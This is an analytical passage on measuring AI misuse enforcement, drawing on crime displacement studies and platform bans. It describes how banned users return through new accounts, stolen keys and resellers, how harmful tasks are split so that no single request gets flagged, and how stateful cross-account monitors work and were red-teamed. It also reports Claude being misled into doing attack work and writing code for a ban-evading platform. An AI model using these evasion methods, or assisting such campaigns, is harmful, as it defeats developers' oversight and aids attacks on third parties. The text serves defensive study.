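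The review probably also missed some displacement. Many of the evaluations had weak designs, and Guerette notes that offenders may move to another police force's area, or to seldom-reported crimes such as internet fraud and shoplifting. Still, there is good evidence that much crime does not move to neighbouring areas. An evaluation of the New Deal for Communities, a British regeneration programme, examined 383 zones around the treated neighbourhoods. It found diffusion in 23% of them, displacement in 2%, and no sign of either in the rest.

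Guerette argues that offenders move only when the new crime is worth its risk and effort. If the local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter won't travel across town to steal. Offenders also prefer places and methods they know, so displacement should weaken with distance from the original spot, though he warns that few studies have tested this. Career criminals and people paying for an addiction are more likely to look for another crime to commit. Displacement also depends on how similar the alternative is. When banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell and researchers found no shift to bank robbery, which is very different from mugging someone who has just withdrawn money.

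One of his cases shows how easily people can assume displacement. After police closed a street market for marijuana in Newport News, Virginia, people claimed that it had moved to another corner. A closer look showed that the other market sold heroin, was much smaller and included none of the marijuana dealers.

### Protection that offenders can and cannot see

Two studies of the same anti-theft device suggest that displacement depends on what offenders know. LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, which lets the police find the car after a theft. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied its spread through American cities. Thieves could not tell which cars had a transmitter, so every car became riskier to steal. They found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack was available, while other crimes did not change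 appreciably. They estimated that the owners who paid for the device received less than a tenth of its total benefit and that the rest went to other people, which makes this an unusually clear case of diffusion.

In Mexico the protection was much easier to recognise. Ford fitted LoJack to certain new models only in some states, and thieves could learn which models and states these were. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that thefts of the protected cars fell by about half, but that thefts of the same models rose in states without the device. The displacement was only partial, but its direction fits the explanation above, since the thieves evidently wanted those particular models and knew where they could still steal them safely.

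Airport security is a visible measure against highly motivated offenders. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 with a statistical model that allowed one type of attack to affect the others. After airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. A group that wants hostages and publicity can get both without boarding an aircraft. Counting only hijackings would therefore have overstated the detectors' success.

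### Communities banned from online platforms

Online communities are a closer comparison to AI services, because moving takes a few clicks. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities that had to leave Reddit, a large discussion site. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for self-described involuntary celibates, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most users from posting on r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Leading members of both forums set up independent websites and urged the others to follow. The researchers collected every post they could from Reddit for the 120 days before each move and from the new site for the 120 days after.

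| | r/The_Donald, before and after | r/Incels, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 80,002 → 38,510 | 18,088 → 2,270 |
| Posts and comments | 2.95 million → 2.67 million | 358,000 → 411,000 |
| Posts and comments per user | 37 → 69 | 20 → 181 |

The number of users fell by 52% in one community and 87% in the other, which makes the measures look very effective. They look much weaker when judged by posts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report that posting fell significantly in both communities, yet the raw total for the Incels community rose by 15%. The two results may differ because the estimates concern daily activity around the move, and a community that shrank at first and then grew could end up with a higher total.

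Posts per user rose after the bans because the less committed members didn't move to the new sites. The researchers found identical usernames on the old and new sites, 8,651 for r/The_Donald and 286 for r/Incels. These people had been more active than average on Reddit, and they posted less after the move. A flag rate measured per user could likewise rise after a safeguard drives out the casual misusers, even if the remaining users misuse the system less than before.

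The departures don't show how many people gave up, because somebody missing from the new site may have joined a different forum, on Reddit or elsewhere, and the study covered only one destination for each community. Earlier research on Reddit's 2015 bans is more encouraging, as users who stayed on the site afterwards used far less hate speech. But the r/The_Donald users who moved became more hostile on the new site, particularly about political opponents, so some of this displacement was malign. Most of the changes in the Incels community were not statistically significant.

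So many members failed to arrive probably partly because a forum is worth visiting for the other people there. A website with half the members is a poorer substitute even if its software is identical, and newcomers are less likely to come across it.

More recent evidence is less favourable to bans. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines three neighbouring websites after lawmakers and a platform acted against sexual images made of people without their consent. Posts and requests rose on these sites, and the increases lasted. On one site, though, the rise began before the intervention. Its users may have expected the intervention and moved early, or the site may have been growing anyway, in which case some of the later increases may not be displacement.

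### Police action against DDoS-for-hire websites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or knock an opponent out of a game. Like many people who misuse AI, these customers use a service to do something they couldn't do on their own.

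*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that attack traffic fell only temporarily after the FBI took down 15 booter websites in December 2018. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger campaign. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 police seized 11, nine of which they had already seized in December. The researchers hosted the warning page shown at the seized addresses, so they could count the visits.

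To find out whether the attacks themselves had stopped, they needed data that did not come from the seized websites. They used records from two networks of honeypots, which are decoy machines that imitate the servers attackers exploit. They also used alerts from customers of NETSCOUT, a network security company, and the attack totals that booters publish to impress customers. For each series, they fitted a model with a long-term trend and seasonal effects, then tested whether attacks fell below the expected level after each round of seizures.

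Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most of their customers did not follow, and the new addresses received 80 to 90% less traffic than the old ones had. Some owners gave up, and one offered his source code for sale.

Attacks fell by much less than the traffic and soon recovered. The December seizures coincided with a drop of 20 to 40% in attacks worldwide. In one honeypot network, the weekly count fell from about 45,000 to 25,000, stayed low for about six weeks, and then rose above its previous level. The seizures may not have caused all of this drop, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four data sources showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. After the May seizures, all 11 booters returned and none of the four sources showed a significant fall in attacks.

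The honeypots showed that demand had not collapsed, which the owner of a seized booter could not have learned from his own traffic alone. Vu and colleagues can't say exactly where the customers went. Two major booters that had accounted for over half of self-reported attacks survived both rounds of seizures, but they did not grow unusually fast after December. New, smaller booters accounted for the recovery. Some customers also knew of alternatives, since about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized booter also visited at least one other seized booter. The share that visited more than one booter is probably higher, because the researchers could not see visits to booters that were still running.

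Displacement was large here because booters are much alike and trying a new one costs a few dollars. A measure aimed at customers seems to have worked better for a while. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency used search advertisements to tell people looking for booters that the attacks were illegal. Over those six months, attacks on British targets stayed flat while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

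The agency also set up fake booters around the time of the December seizures. People who registered on them received a warning about the law. As with the hidden transmitters, customers could not easily tell which sites were safe, and the agency hoped this would reduce trust in all of them. Forum members warned one another about the trap and wrote more often about fear of arrest. But the fake sites had only about 7,000 visits in two months, and their effect cannot be separated from that of the seizures in the attack data.

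### Which of these conditions hold for AI services

Distance and the need to scout a new area keep some burglars from moving to the next street when an alley is gated, but someone blocked by one chatbot can paste the same request into a rival service in another browser tab. The low displacement rates in the crime review therefore give little reason to expect low rates for AI misuse, at least for simple tasks. A scammer who wants messages translated is in much the same position as a booter customer.

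Reddit's restrictions halved the number of r/The_Donald users, but that is a poor basis for expecting an AI ban to halve the number of misusers. A forum loses value when its members don't move together, whereas a misuser working alone gets the same answers from a model whether or not anyone else uses it. Misusers with harder tasks, such as network intrusion, lose more by moving to an open-weight model, but that loss doesn't depend on how many others move too.

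Some people who trigger a classifier must be curious, bored or trying their luck, and many of them will probably drop the idea after a refusal, as casual shoplifters do. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what proportion of flagged users fit this description. If they send most of the flagged requests but would have caused little of the harm, deterring them would lower the flag rate a great deal and the risk only slightly.

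A refusal is also a very visible form of protection. A misuser who is refused learns at once, and with almost no effort, that this service won't help with this wording. A car thief in Mexico learned less from looking at a parked Ford. Companies can make some of their monitoring less visible by acting on accounts without refusing immediately. That might make the situation more like the American LoJack case, if misusers believe that other companies are monitoring them too.

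A classifier has an advantage over a police raid because it stays on. After the December seizures, police didn't seize more booters for nearly five months, and attacks recovered within about six weeks as new sellers set up. A misuser who waits six weeks and tries the same AI service again will meet the same classifier or a better one. But a new open-weight model released in the meantime can give him a replacement, as the new booters did for their customers.

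Diffusion of benefits seems possible among commercial services. A misuser who loses an account at one company may reasonably suspect that its competitors also watch for misuse, and may overestimate how closely they watch. He has much less reason to suspect that anyone is monitoring a model downloaded to his own computer.

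## Banned users who return through new accounts, stolen keys and resellers

People whose accounts are banned may keep using the same service. Developers' reports describe them opening new accounts under other names, using keys stolen from legitimate customers, and buying access from resellers. A key is a password-like code that lets software send requests and charges them to the customer's account. A reseller passes many people's requests through accounts the reseller controls. The developer may then count fewer flagged accounts even though the same people are still misusing its models.

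### Replacement accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a software platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer them. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and at evading immunity. Investigators linked the request to the platform, banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised where its traffic came from. The operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform again, using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

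After the ban, the operator also changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change and helped edit papers on the virus. Biology flags from this group would have fallen, partly because some of its misuse had moved to other providers. But the group was still using Claude, and the research continued.

The largest networks of replacement accounts belong to companies that practise unauthorised distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, mostly through commercial services that resell access. When Anthropic banned one account in such a network, another replaced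 it.

Bans on a much larger scale did not stop Alibaba, according to Anthropic. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts run by the company's operators, the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. The ban count alone would have made the enforcement look successful.

These networks differed widely in how many requests each account sent. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. An ordinary customer could easily send six requests a day, so Moonshot's campaign would be hard to detect from the volume on a single account.

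Smaller operations use several accounts too. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who had rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. It banned the accounts and, expecting the person to try again, built detections based on how the operation worked.

### Keys stolen from customers

In three of Anthropic's cases, intruders used other people's keys to run their attacks. One group, with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, used a single stolen key for about three weeks. In that time it broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a nonprofit organisation. In another case, a French-speaking activist worked entirely with stolen keys for a month, attacking European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

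The remaining case is the most direct example of how flags can move between accounts. A Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI vendor's systems and stole its keys for several AI providers. The attack software then automatically switched from the criminal's keys to the vendor's. The criminal's account would then have stopped sending requests, while the vendor's account began sending requests for attacks on the vendor and on unrelated targets.

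According to Anthropic, an intruder who steals a key can sell it or use it while somebody else pays for the computing, and the provider attributes the activity to the key's owner. A banned user can use a stolen key in the same way, but these cases don't establish that a ban drove anyone to steal one, since free computing and better concealment are reasons enough.

Owners can discover a theft without a classifier because they get the bill. Kirk (2026) reports in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that a software architect was billed $25,000 for use he had not authorised, and that another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. A thief who uses less may go unnoticed for longer, especially if the owner's normal bill is large.

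Criminals also steal the session tokens that keep a user signed in. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* explains that a thief who reuses a token is effectively logged in as the owner, which makes abuse harder to detect. In September 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* reported that malware had captured active Claude sessions from customers' devices. According to Paubox's *Infostealer malware lets hackers hijack Claude user accounts* (2026), Anthropic signed out the affected users, removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges, but did not disclose how many accounts the thieves had used. Because signing out a victim is not a ban, even a large number of these thefts could leave the ban count unchanged.

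### Resellers

A reseller's account combines requests from people who may have no connection to one another. Anthropic investigated an account that had drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, although it first looked like a single scientist's. The customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one of them had produced the grant application in about an hour. The account's operator had signed in through the same intermediary computers as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

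Resellers can run many accounts at once. Anthropic found one network that controlled more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect. If the developer bans one account, the reseller can move its customers to another, and they may not notice.

Resellers also don't always provide the model they advertise. According to Anthropic, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. A banned user who bought from this group would have stopped using Claude without knowing it, and anyone who later used the stolen credentials would have looked like the customer they were stolen from.

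### What the developer would count

Suppose twelve people misuse a service in a month. Six are persistent and trigger four flags each, and the other six trigger one flag each, making 30 flags in total. At the end of the month the developer bans every flagged account, unless it discovers that someone stole the owner's key, and then it issues a new key instead. The table compares what the developer would count if the same people sent the same requests by different routes. It leaves out false flags.

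| Route | Flagged accounts | Flags per flagged account | Share flagged more than once | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account each | 12 | 2.5 | 50% | 12 |
| Replacement accounts, one flag on each | 30 | 1 | 0% | 30 |
| Stolen keys, one customer's key each | 12 | 2.5 | 50% | 0 |
| One shared reseller account | 1 | 30 | 100% | 1 |

If the twelve people open replacement accounts, they look like 30 first-time offenders, and bans more than double. They look like a single, very persistent offender if they all go through the reseller instead. In that case, if the developer had banned their original accounts a month earlier, it would now see flagged accounts fall from twelve to one, a 92% drop, even though none of the twelve had stopped misusing the system.

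When misusers use stolen keys, the flag figures are the same as if each misuser had one account, but the flags are recorded against the customers whose keys were stolen. Six innocent customers appear to be repeat offenders. If the developer failed to notice the thefts, it would ban twelve customers and none of the misusers.

The distortions can also cancel out. If five of the persistent misusers shared a reseller account, a sixth used four replacement accounts and the others kept their own, the developer would count 11 flagged accounts and 11 bans, almost the same as in the first row.

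Every row has 30 flags in total, so a developer can avoid these errors by counting flagged requests as well as accounts. In practice, a ban may cause a temporary dip in flagged requests while people arrange new access. A developer that measures only the first few days after a wave of bans could mistake this dip for deterrence.

Replacement accounts may have contributed to the eightfold rise in Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026, but the networks described in its February post explain very little of it. Even if Anthropic banned all of the networks' 24,000 accounts in that period, they would make up about 0.2% of the 11.4 million bans.

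### Linking accounts to the same people

Developers recognise returning users by looking for what the old and new accounts share. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. In Moonshot's case, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI found a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Developers can also compare network addresses and devices, and look for similar content across accounts. Comparing content matters most when people split a task into harmless-looking requests.

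Any one of these signals can link innocent people to banned users. Families share payment cards, offices share network connections and libraries share computers. Suppose that a service gets a million new accounts, 500 of which belong to people it has banned. A signal that matches 90% of the returning users and 0.1% of everyone else would pick out 450 returning users and about 1,000 innocent people. If the developer banned every match, more than two-thirds of the bans would be mistaken.

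Requiring a second signal greatly reduces the number of innocent people picked out. If it matches 80% of the returning users and 1% of the innocent people already picked out, 360 returning users and about 10 innocent people remain. The developer misses the other 140 of the 500 returning users. The calculation assumes that the two signals are independent for innocent people. Students on the same campus may share a network and ask about the same coursework, so the second signal would clear fewer of them.

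Sometimes the evidence is too weak to show whether two operations are connected. In June 2026 OpenAI described an account on the social media site X that belonged to a Chinese influence operation. The account had posted images previously shared by another Chinese operation, which OpenAI had exposed the year before. OpenAI judged that this was not enough to establish a connection. Chinese influence operations might reuse each other's images without sharing any staff.

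Even when a developer has linked accounts correctly, it still has to decide which ones to ban. Anthropic identified nine accounts associated with a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for armed drones. Eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Closing every linked account makes it harder for the group to continue, but when the developer has misjudged a link, it also punishes people whose own requests were harmless.

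Mistaken bans do more harm when a whole organisation loses access. *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately* discusses reports of companies losing access to Claude. No AI Lockout, a campaign website, complains that ordinary users who lose an account can only fill in a form, while public pressure can sometimes make a platform reconsider. Anthropic's appeals figures, given earlier, suggest that wrongful bans are not rare in absolute terms.

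Linking accounts reduces users' privacy even when every link is correct. A developer can't know in advance which accounts a banned person will open, so it has to keep and compare data about everyone. Some businesses have arrangements under which nobody stores their requests, often for good reasons such as protecting confidential information. The chikungunya researchers reached Claude through partners with such arrangements. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology capabilities will require some data retention, along with evidence of who the users and their institutions are.

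### Identity checks

An identity check makes a replacement account harder to open, because a banned person needs another convincing identity as well as another email address. *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, which compares two versions of Anthropic's help page, records that the company was introducing such checks for a few uses in April 2026. By September, Anthropic could require a check when it saw signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts that failed to complete one. It had also tightened verification for student, start-up and security-research accounts, the types it says people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

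These checks do much less against stolen keys and resellers. The owner of a stolen key may have passed the check long ago, so the thief doesn't have to. Once one person passes, a reseller can serve many customers who would fail. Determined criminals can also defeat the checks. According to Anthropic, the Russian-speaking intruder who took the AI vendor's keys had got verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces despite their identity checks.

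The check requires honest users to hand over sensitive documents, which someone could later steal or misuse. People without suitable documents may lose access, as may dissidents or whistleblowers who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Checking only accounts that show signs of abuse spares most users, but an account without those signs can avoid the check. Because failing to verify leads to a ban, some banned users will be people who simply didn't want to show their documents.

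### How often banned users come back

Nobody has published the share of banned users who return. OpenAI says that scammers, especially large scam centres, very often try to restart after a disruption, with some changes to their behaviour. Stop News, described earlier, did the same. In a case in Kenya, OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after a ban, which led Anthropic to a political influence campaign on its own service. These cases show that banned users return often enough for investigators to plan for it.

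Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it found, and says they aren't typical misuse. OpenAI's discussion of Chinese government-linked users is also based on a selection of its disruptions. Organised groups with money or state backing probably return more often than a teenager who loses an account after asking for malware, and they are much more likely to appear in a report. The return rate among published cases could therefore be far higher than the rate among all banned users.

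However, a developer can count only the returning users it recognises. If the service in the linking example banned 10,000 people and 500 came back, it would recognise 360 of them and report a return rate of 3.6% instead of 5%. A developer with the same true return rate that recognised only a tenth of returning users would report 0.5%, and its bans would appear more effective.

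## Misuse split into requests that each look harmless

Some misusers divide a harmful task into pieces that each look like ordinary work. A classifier that scores one request or conversation at a time may then have nothing to flag, even if it makes no mistakes. By contrast, banned users who come back through new accounts or resellers often send the same kinds of request as before, which a classifier can still flag.

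### Harm that exists only in the combination

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define this kind of misuse formally. If h is a harmful goal and q₁ to qₖ are a user's requests, then:

{q₁, …, qₖ} ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

The symbol ⊨ here means "is enough to accomplish". All the requests together accomplish the goal, but no single one does.

A classifier that receives only a single request has to give it the same score whoever sent it. A removal firm and a burglar might both ask for a building's floor plan, and a classifier that flagged the burglar's request would flag the removal firm's too. Lowering the threshold for a flag therefore adds false flags without distinguishing the burglar from the removal firm.

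In the three-world example at the start, the service received 2,000 harmful requests and raised 1,600 true flags. Suppose those requests came from 100 operations of 20 requests each, and 50 of the operations then split up their work so that no single request looks harmful. The classifier still flags 80% of the other 1,000 harmful requests, so true flags fall to 800. This is world C, because there is as much misuse as before. But a reviewer who judged requests one at a time would count only 1,000 harmful requests and measure a recall of 0.8, as in world A, so the misuse would look deterred.

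### The November 2025 espionage case

The best-documented real case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which the group had split into technical tasks that each looked legitimate.

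Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because the activity was sustained. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. A classifier can't detect that pattern from any single request, and a slower campaign might have gone unnoticed for longer. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

Anthropic doesn't say how many of the requests its classifiers flagged, so we can't tell from this case what happened to the flag rate. The group also misled Claude about the purpose of the work, so splitting up the work was not the only reason the group got as far as it did. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the splitting method had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

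Whole accounts can look harmless too. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI had found a cluster of accounts whose behaviour was consistent with that of North Korean groups. Each account kept almost entirely to one technical subject, so a reviewer who opened just one might have taken its user for a software developer with a narrow interest.

### Monitors that remember earlier requests

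A stateful monitor judges a request together with earlier ones. The simplest kind follows a single user. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested one that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious past requests and has a language model judge them together. A monitor that kept only the latest requests would lose a suspicious one after enough ordinary requests.

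AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. With the larger of two judge models, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users, but with the smaller one it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, still fell when harmless requests made up more of a misuser's history. Monitoring users also requires linking all of a user's requests to one identifier, which replacement accounts and stolen keys prevent.

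Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that works across accounts. It handles each new request as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor, which is a language model, reads the request and the conversation so far and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
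3. The system compares the embedding e with the centre cⱼ of every existing cluster and finds the largest dot product ⟨e, cⱼ⟩, which identifies the most similar cluster. If the match is close enough, the request joins that cluster, whichever account it came from. Otherwise it starts a new one.
4. The cluster stores its suspicious conversations, without duplicates, and the system adds up the highest scores.
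5. The system escalates if that sum passes a threshold and enough of the stored conversations are suspicious in their own right. It also escalates if the new request is suspicious but not quite suspicious enough to refuse outright. A second language model then reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to allow the new request.

Suppose the ordinary monitor refuses requests that score 0.8 or more, and a cluster of related requests goes to a second model when its four highest scores add up to more than 1.5. Four accounts each send a related request that scores 0.4. Each request is well below the refusal threshold, but the scores add up to 1.6, so the second model reads all four.

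The clusters also keep the monitor fast, because it compares each new request with the cluster centres, which are far fewer than the stored conversations. Comparing the request with every conversation would take longer as the records grew. The second model is slow, but the system seldom calls it. For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to that of the ordinary monitor alone.

### What the tests found

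Brown and colleagues first tested the ordinary monitor, which reads a whole conversation but has no memory of others. It caught almost all misuse that the researchers split up within a single conversation. When they spread the misuse over separate accounts, it caught only about 20% at modest false positive rates.

In the main test, the researchers hid 50 split-up tasks among harmless coding and web-browsing conversations, and they repeated the test five times with new harmless conversations. The tasks came from security exercises, which they treated as forbidden for the test. A task counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation counted as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

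| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The ordinary monitor did much better here than in the first test, where its figure was 20%, but the set-ups differed, so the tests' figures can't be combined. Within the main test, the stateful monitor was clearly better than the ordinary one, refusing fewer than half as many harmless conversations to catch 85% of campaigns at the higher traffic level.

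Brown and colleagues also report that it caught campaigns about 30% earlier. At the setting in the last row, its detection time by their measure was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. The measure counts a missed campaign as detected at the very end, so a monitor that catches more campaigns will look faster even if it is no quicker on the campaigns both monitors catch. Some of the 30% probably comes from this.

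The researchers reported that the advantage persisted but narrowed as harmless traffic grew. The table doesn't show by how much, because its rows for the two traffic levels use different false positive rates. More traffic makes a campaign harder to detect because the number of harmless conversations that look suspicious varies more by chance. Suppose a campaign adds eight moderately suspicious conversations to a cluster, and 1% of harmless conversations look equally suspicious. If the cluster has 200 harmless conversations, about two of them look suspicious, and the extra eight stand out. If it has 20,000, about 200 look suspicious, and that number typically varies by about 14 between such clusters, so eight more would go unnoticed. The developer then has to raise the threshold to avoid escalating every busy cluster, and misses the campaign.

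Misuse is probably even harder to detect on real services. The running example has about 5,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, 50 times the highest ratio in the test. Even the lowest false positive rate in the table, 1.47% of conversations, is far above the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged. The harmless traffic in the test was also mostly ordinary coding and web tasks. A service with many security professionals would probably get more false alarms, because their legitimate work looks much more like the test campaigns.

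Six testers who could see all of the monitor's scores and clusters also spent two months trying to get past successive versions of it. The monitor refused their harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. This also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused similar wording across accounts. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, so the researchers changed the system to consider several nearby clusters together. Brown and colleagues say an attacker who works hard enough can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

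### Similar strangers, other providers and deleted records

Requests in a cluster are similar, but their senders may be unrelated. When a company announces a serious flaw in widely used software, thousands of administrators may ask closely related questions on the same day. Brown and colleagues instruct their second model to treat suspicious steps that recur across different sessions as strong evidence of misuse. This is sensible when the sessions belong to a campaign but risky when they come from unrelated administrators. They also tell the model not to refuse merely because a conversation mentions vulnerabilities or patching, and they acknowledge that their policy can block legitimate defensive work.

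Sun and colleagues proved that the log can be identical whether or not separate users pool their answers, so a better second model can't remove this problem entirely. Shared payment methods or devices may provide the missing evidence. The monitor also limits the damage from its mistakes by refusing only the new request instead of banning every account in the cluster.

When a campaign uses several companies' models, as some of the actors OpenAI banned seemed to do, each company sees only part of the evidence. If each company's monitor escalates only after eight suspicious requests, and a campaign sends five to each of two companies, neither company will investigate.

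Companies can partly make up for this by sharing information. Anthropic says other companies had seen some of the same distillation actors on their own platforms, which helped it identify who was behind the campaigns. It now shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories and cloud providers. This works well once somebody has found a campaign, but it doesn't combine weak signals that no company has found suspicious enough to investigate.

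The monitor also has to store other people's conversations so that the second model can read them. If a developer deletes its records after 30 days, it never holds more than about a third of the evidence from a campaign spread evenly over three months. Conversations from customers whose contracts forbid storage never enter the clusters, so the monitor can miss a campaign that reaches the model through those customers. Storing only embeddings and scores would keep less of what people wrote, but the second model would have no text to judge.

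Pramod and colleagues call such a monitor a surveillance mechanism. When it tracks requests across accounts, an innocent person's request may be refused partly because of what strangers wrote. If that person appeals, the developer can't fully explain the decision without revealing the strangers' conversations.

### Counting campaigns instead of requests

When the harm comes from combining requests, it makes sense to count suspected campaigns, meaning sets of requests, possibly from many accounts, that the evidence connects to one harmful goal. In Anthropic's distillation cases, a typical prompt simply asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The company recognised the pattern only because variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Depending on the unit, the activity in these cases counts as 16 million exchanges, 24,000 accounts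 or three campaigns.

The number of campaigns means little without their size. If either DeepSeek or MiniMax had stopped, the number of campaigns would have fallen by a third, but the number of exchanges would have fallen by about 1% without DeepSeek and about 80% without MiniMax. A developer should therefore record how many accounts and requests each campaign used and what it achieved.

Analysts also have to decide where one campaign ends and another begins. Anthropic found several groups of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates with their own tools and working methods, and judged them to be part of one operation. Another analyst might have counted several. The trend in campaign counts is meaningful only if the developer applies the same rule in every period. Still, counting campaigns fits what Anthropic has learned about serious misuse. Orchestration is hard to measure one request at a time,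 and Anthropic concluded from the 832 banned cyber accounts discussed earlier that orchestration now distinguishes high-risk actors from low-risk ones better than technical skill does.

Time to detection is the other useful figure. Developers can measure it in days, or in the number of requests the model answered before anyone noticed the campaign. A developer that finds the same number of campaigns as last year, but sooner, has probably prevented some harm. For example, Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

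Detection can also come too early. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which runs from an AI agent's first harmful commitment to the moment it carries out the overall goal. They tested monitors on 582 conversations in which a user had split up a harmful task, and they allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. Most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful conversations, but their first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50%. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

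An early flag can still prevent the harm, so it may be less of a problem for a safety team than this scoring suggests. But there is less evidence at that point, and someone with an innocent purpose might have taken the same preparatory steps. The results also come from simulated conversations written by a single model. Each task stayed within one conversation, so the results don't show how well monitors time their flags when a task is split across accounts.

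Time to detection can also mislead on a live service, because the developer can calculate it only for campaigns it has found. Suppose it found ten campaigns last year, each after three days. This year a better monitor finds ten more like them, plus five that had been running unnoticed for 60 days. The average rises from three days to 22, although the developer has become better at finding campaigns. Grouping campaigns by the date they began would show that the old monitor missed the five slow ones for part of those 60 days.

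### Why a better monitor can raise the flag rate

The flag rate can mislead in the same way. In the example above, after half the operations split up their work, the classifier raised 1,800 flags and the model answered 1,200 harmful requests. Of those requests, 1,000 belonged to split-up campaigns and 200 were openly harmful requests that the classifier missed.

Now the developer adds a stateful monitor. It catches 30 of the 50 split-up campaigns after eight requests each and refuses the remaining 12 requests in each one, which adds 360 flags. The monitor also wrongly refuses 200 harmless requests.

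| | Classifier alone | With the stateful monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All flags | 1,800 | 2,360 |
| Flag rate | 0.018% | 0.024% |
| Harmful requests answered | 1,200 | 840 |
| Flags a reviewer upholds, judging single requests | 44% | 34% |
| Flags a reviewer upholds, judging whole campaigns | 44% | 49% |

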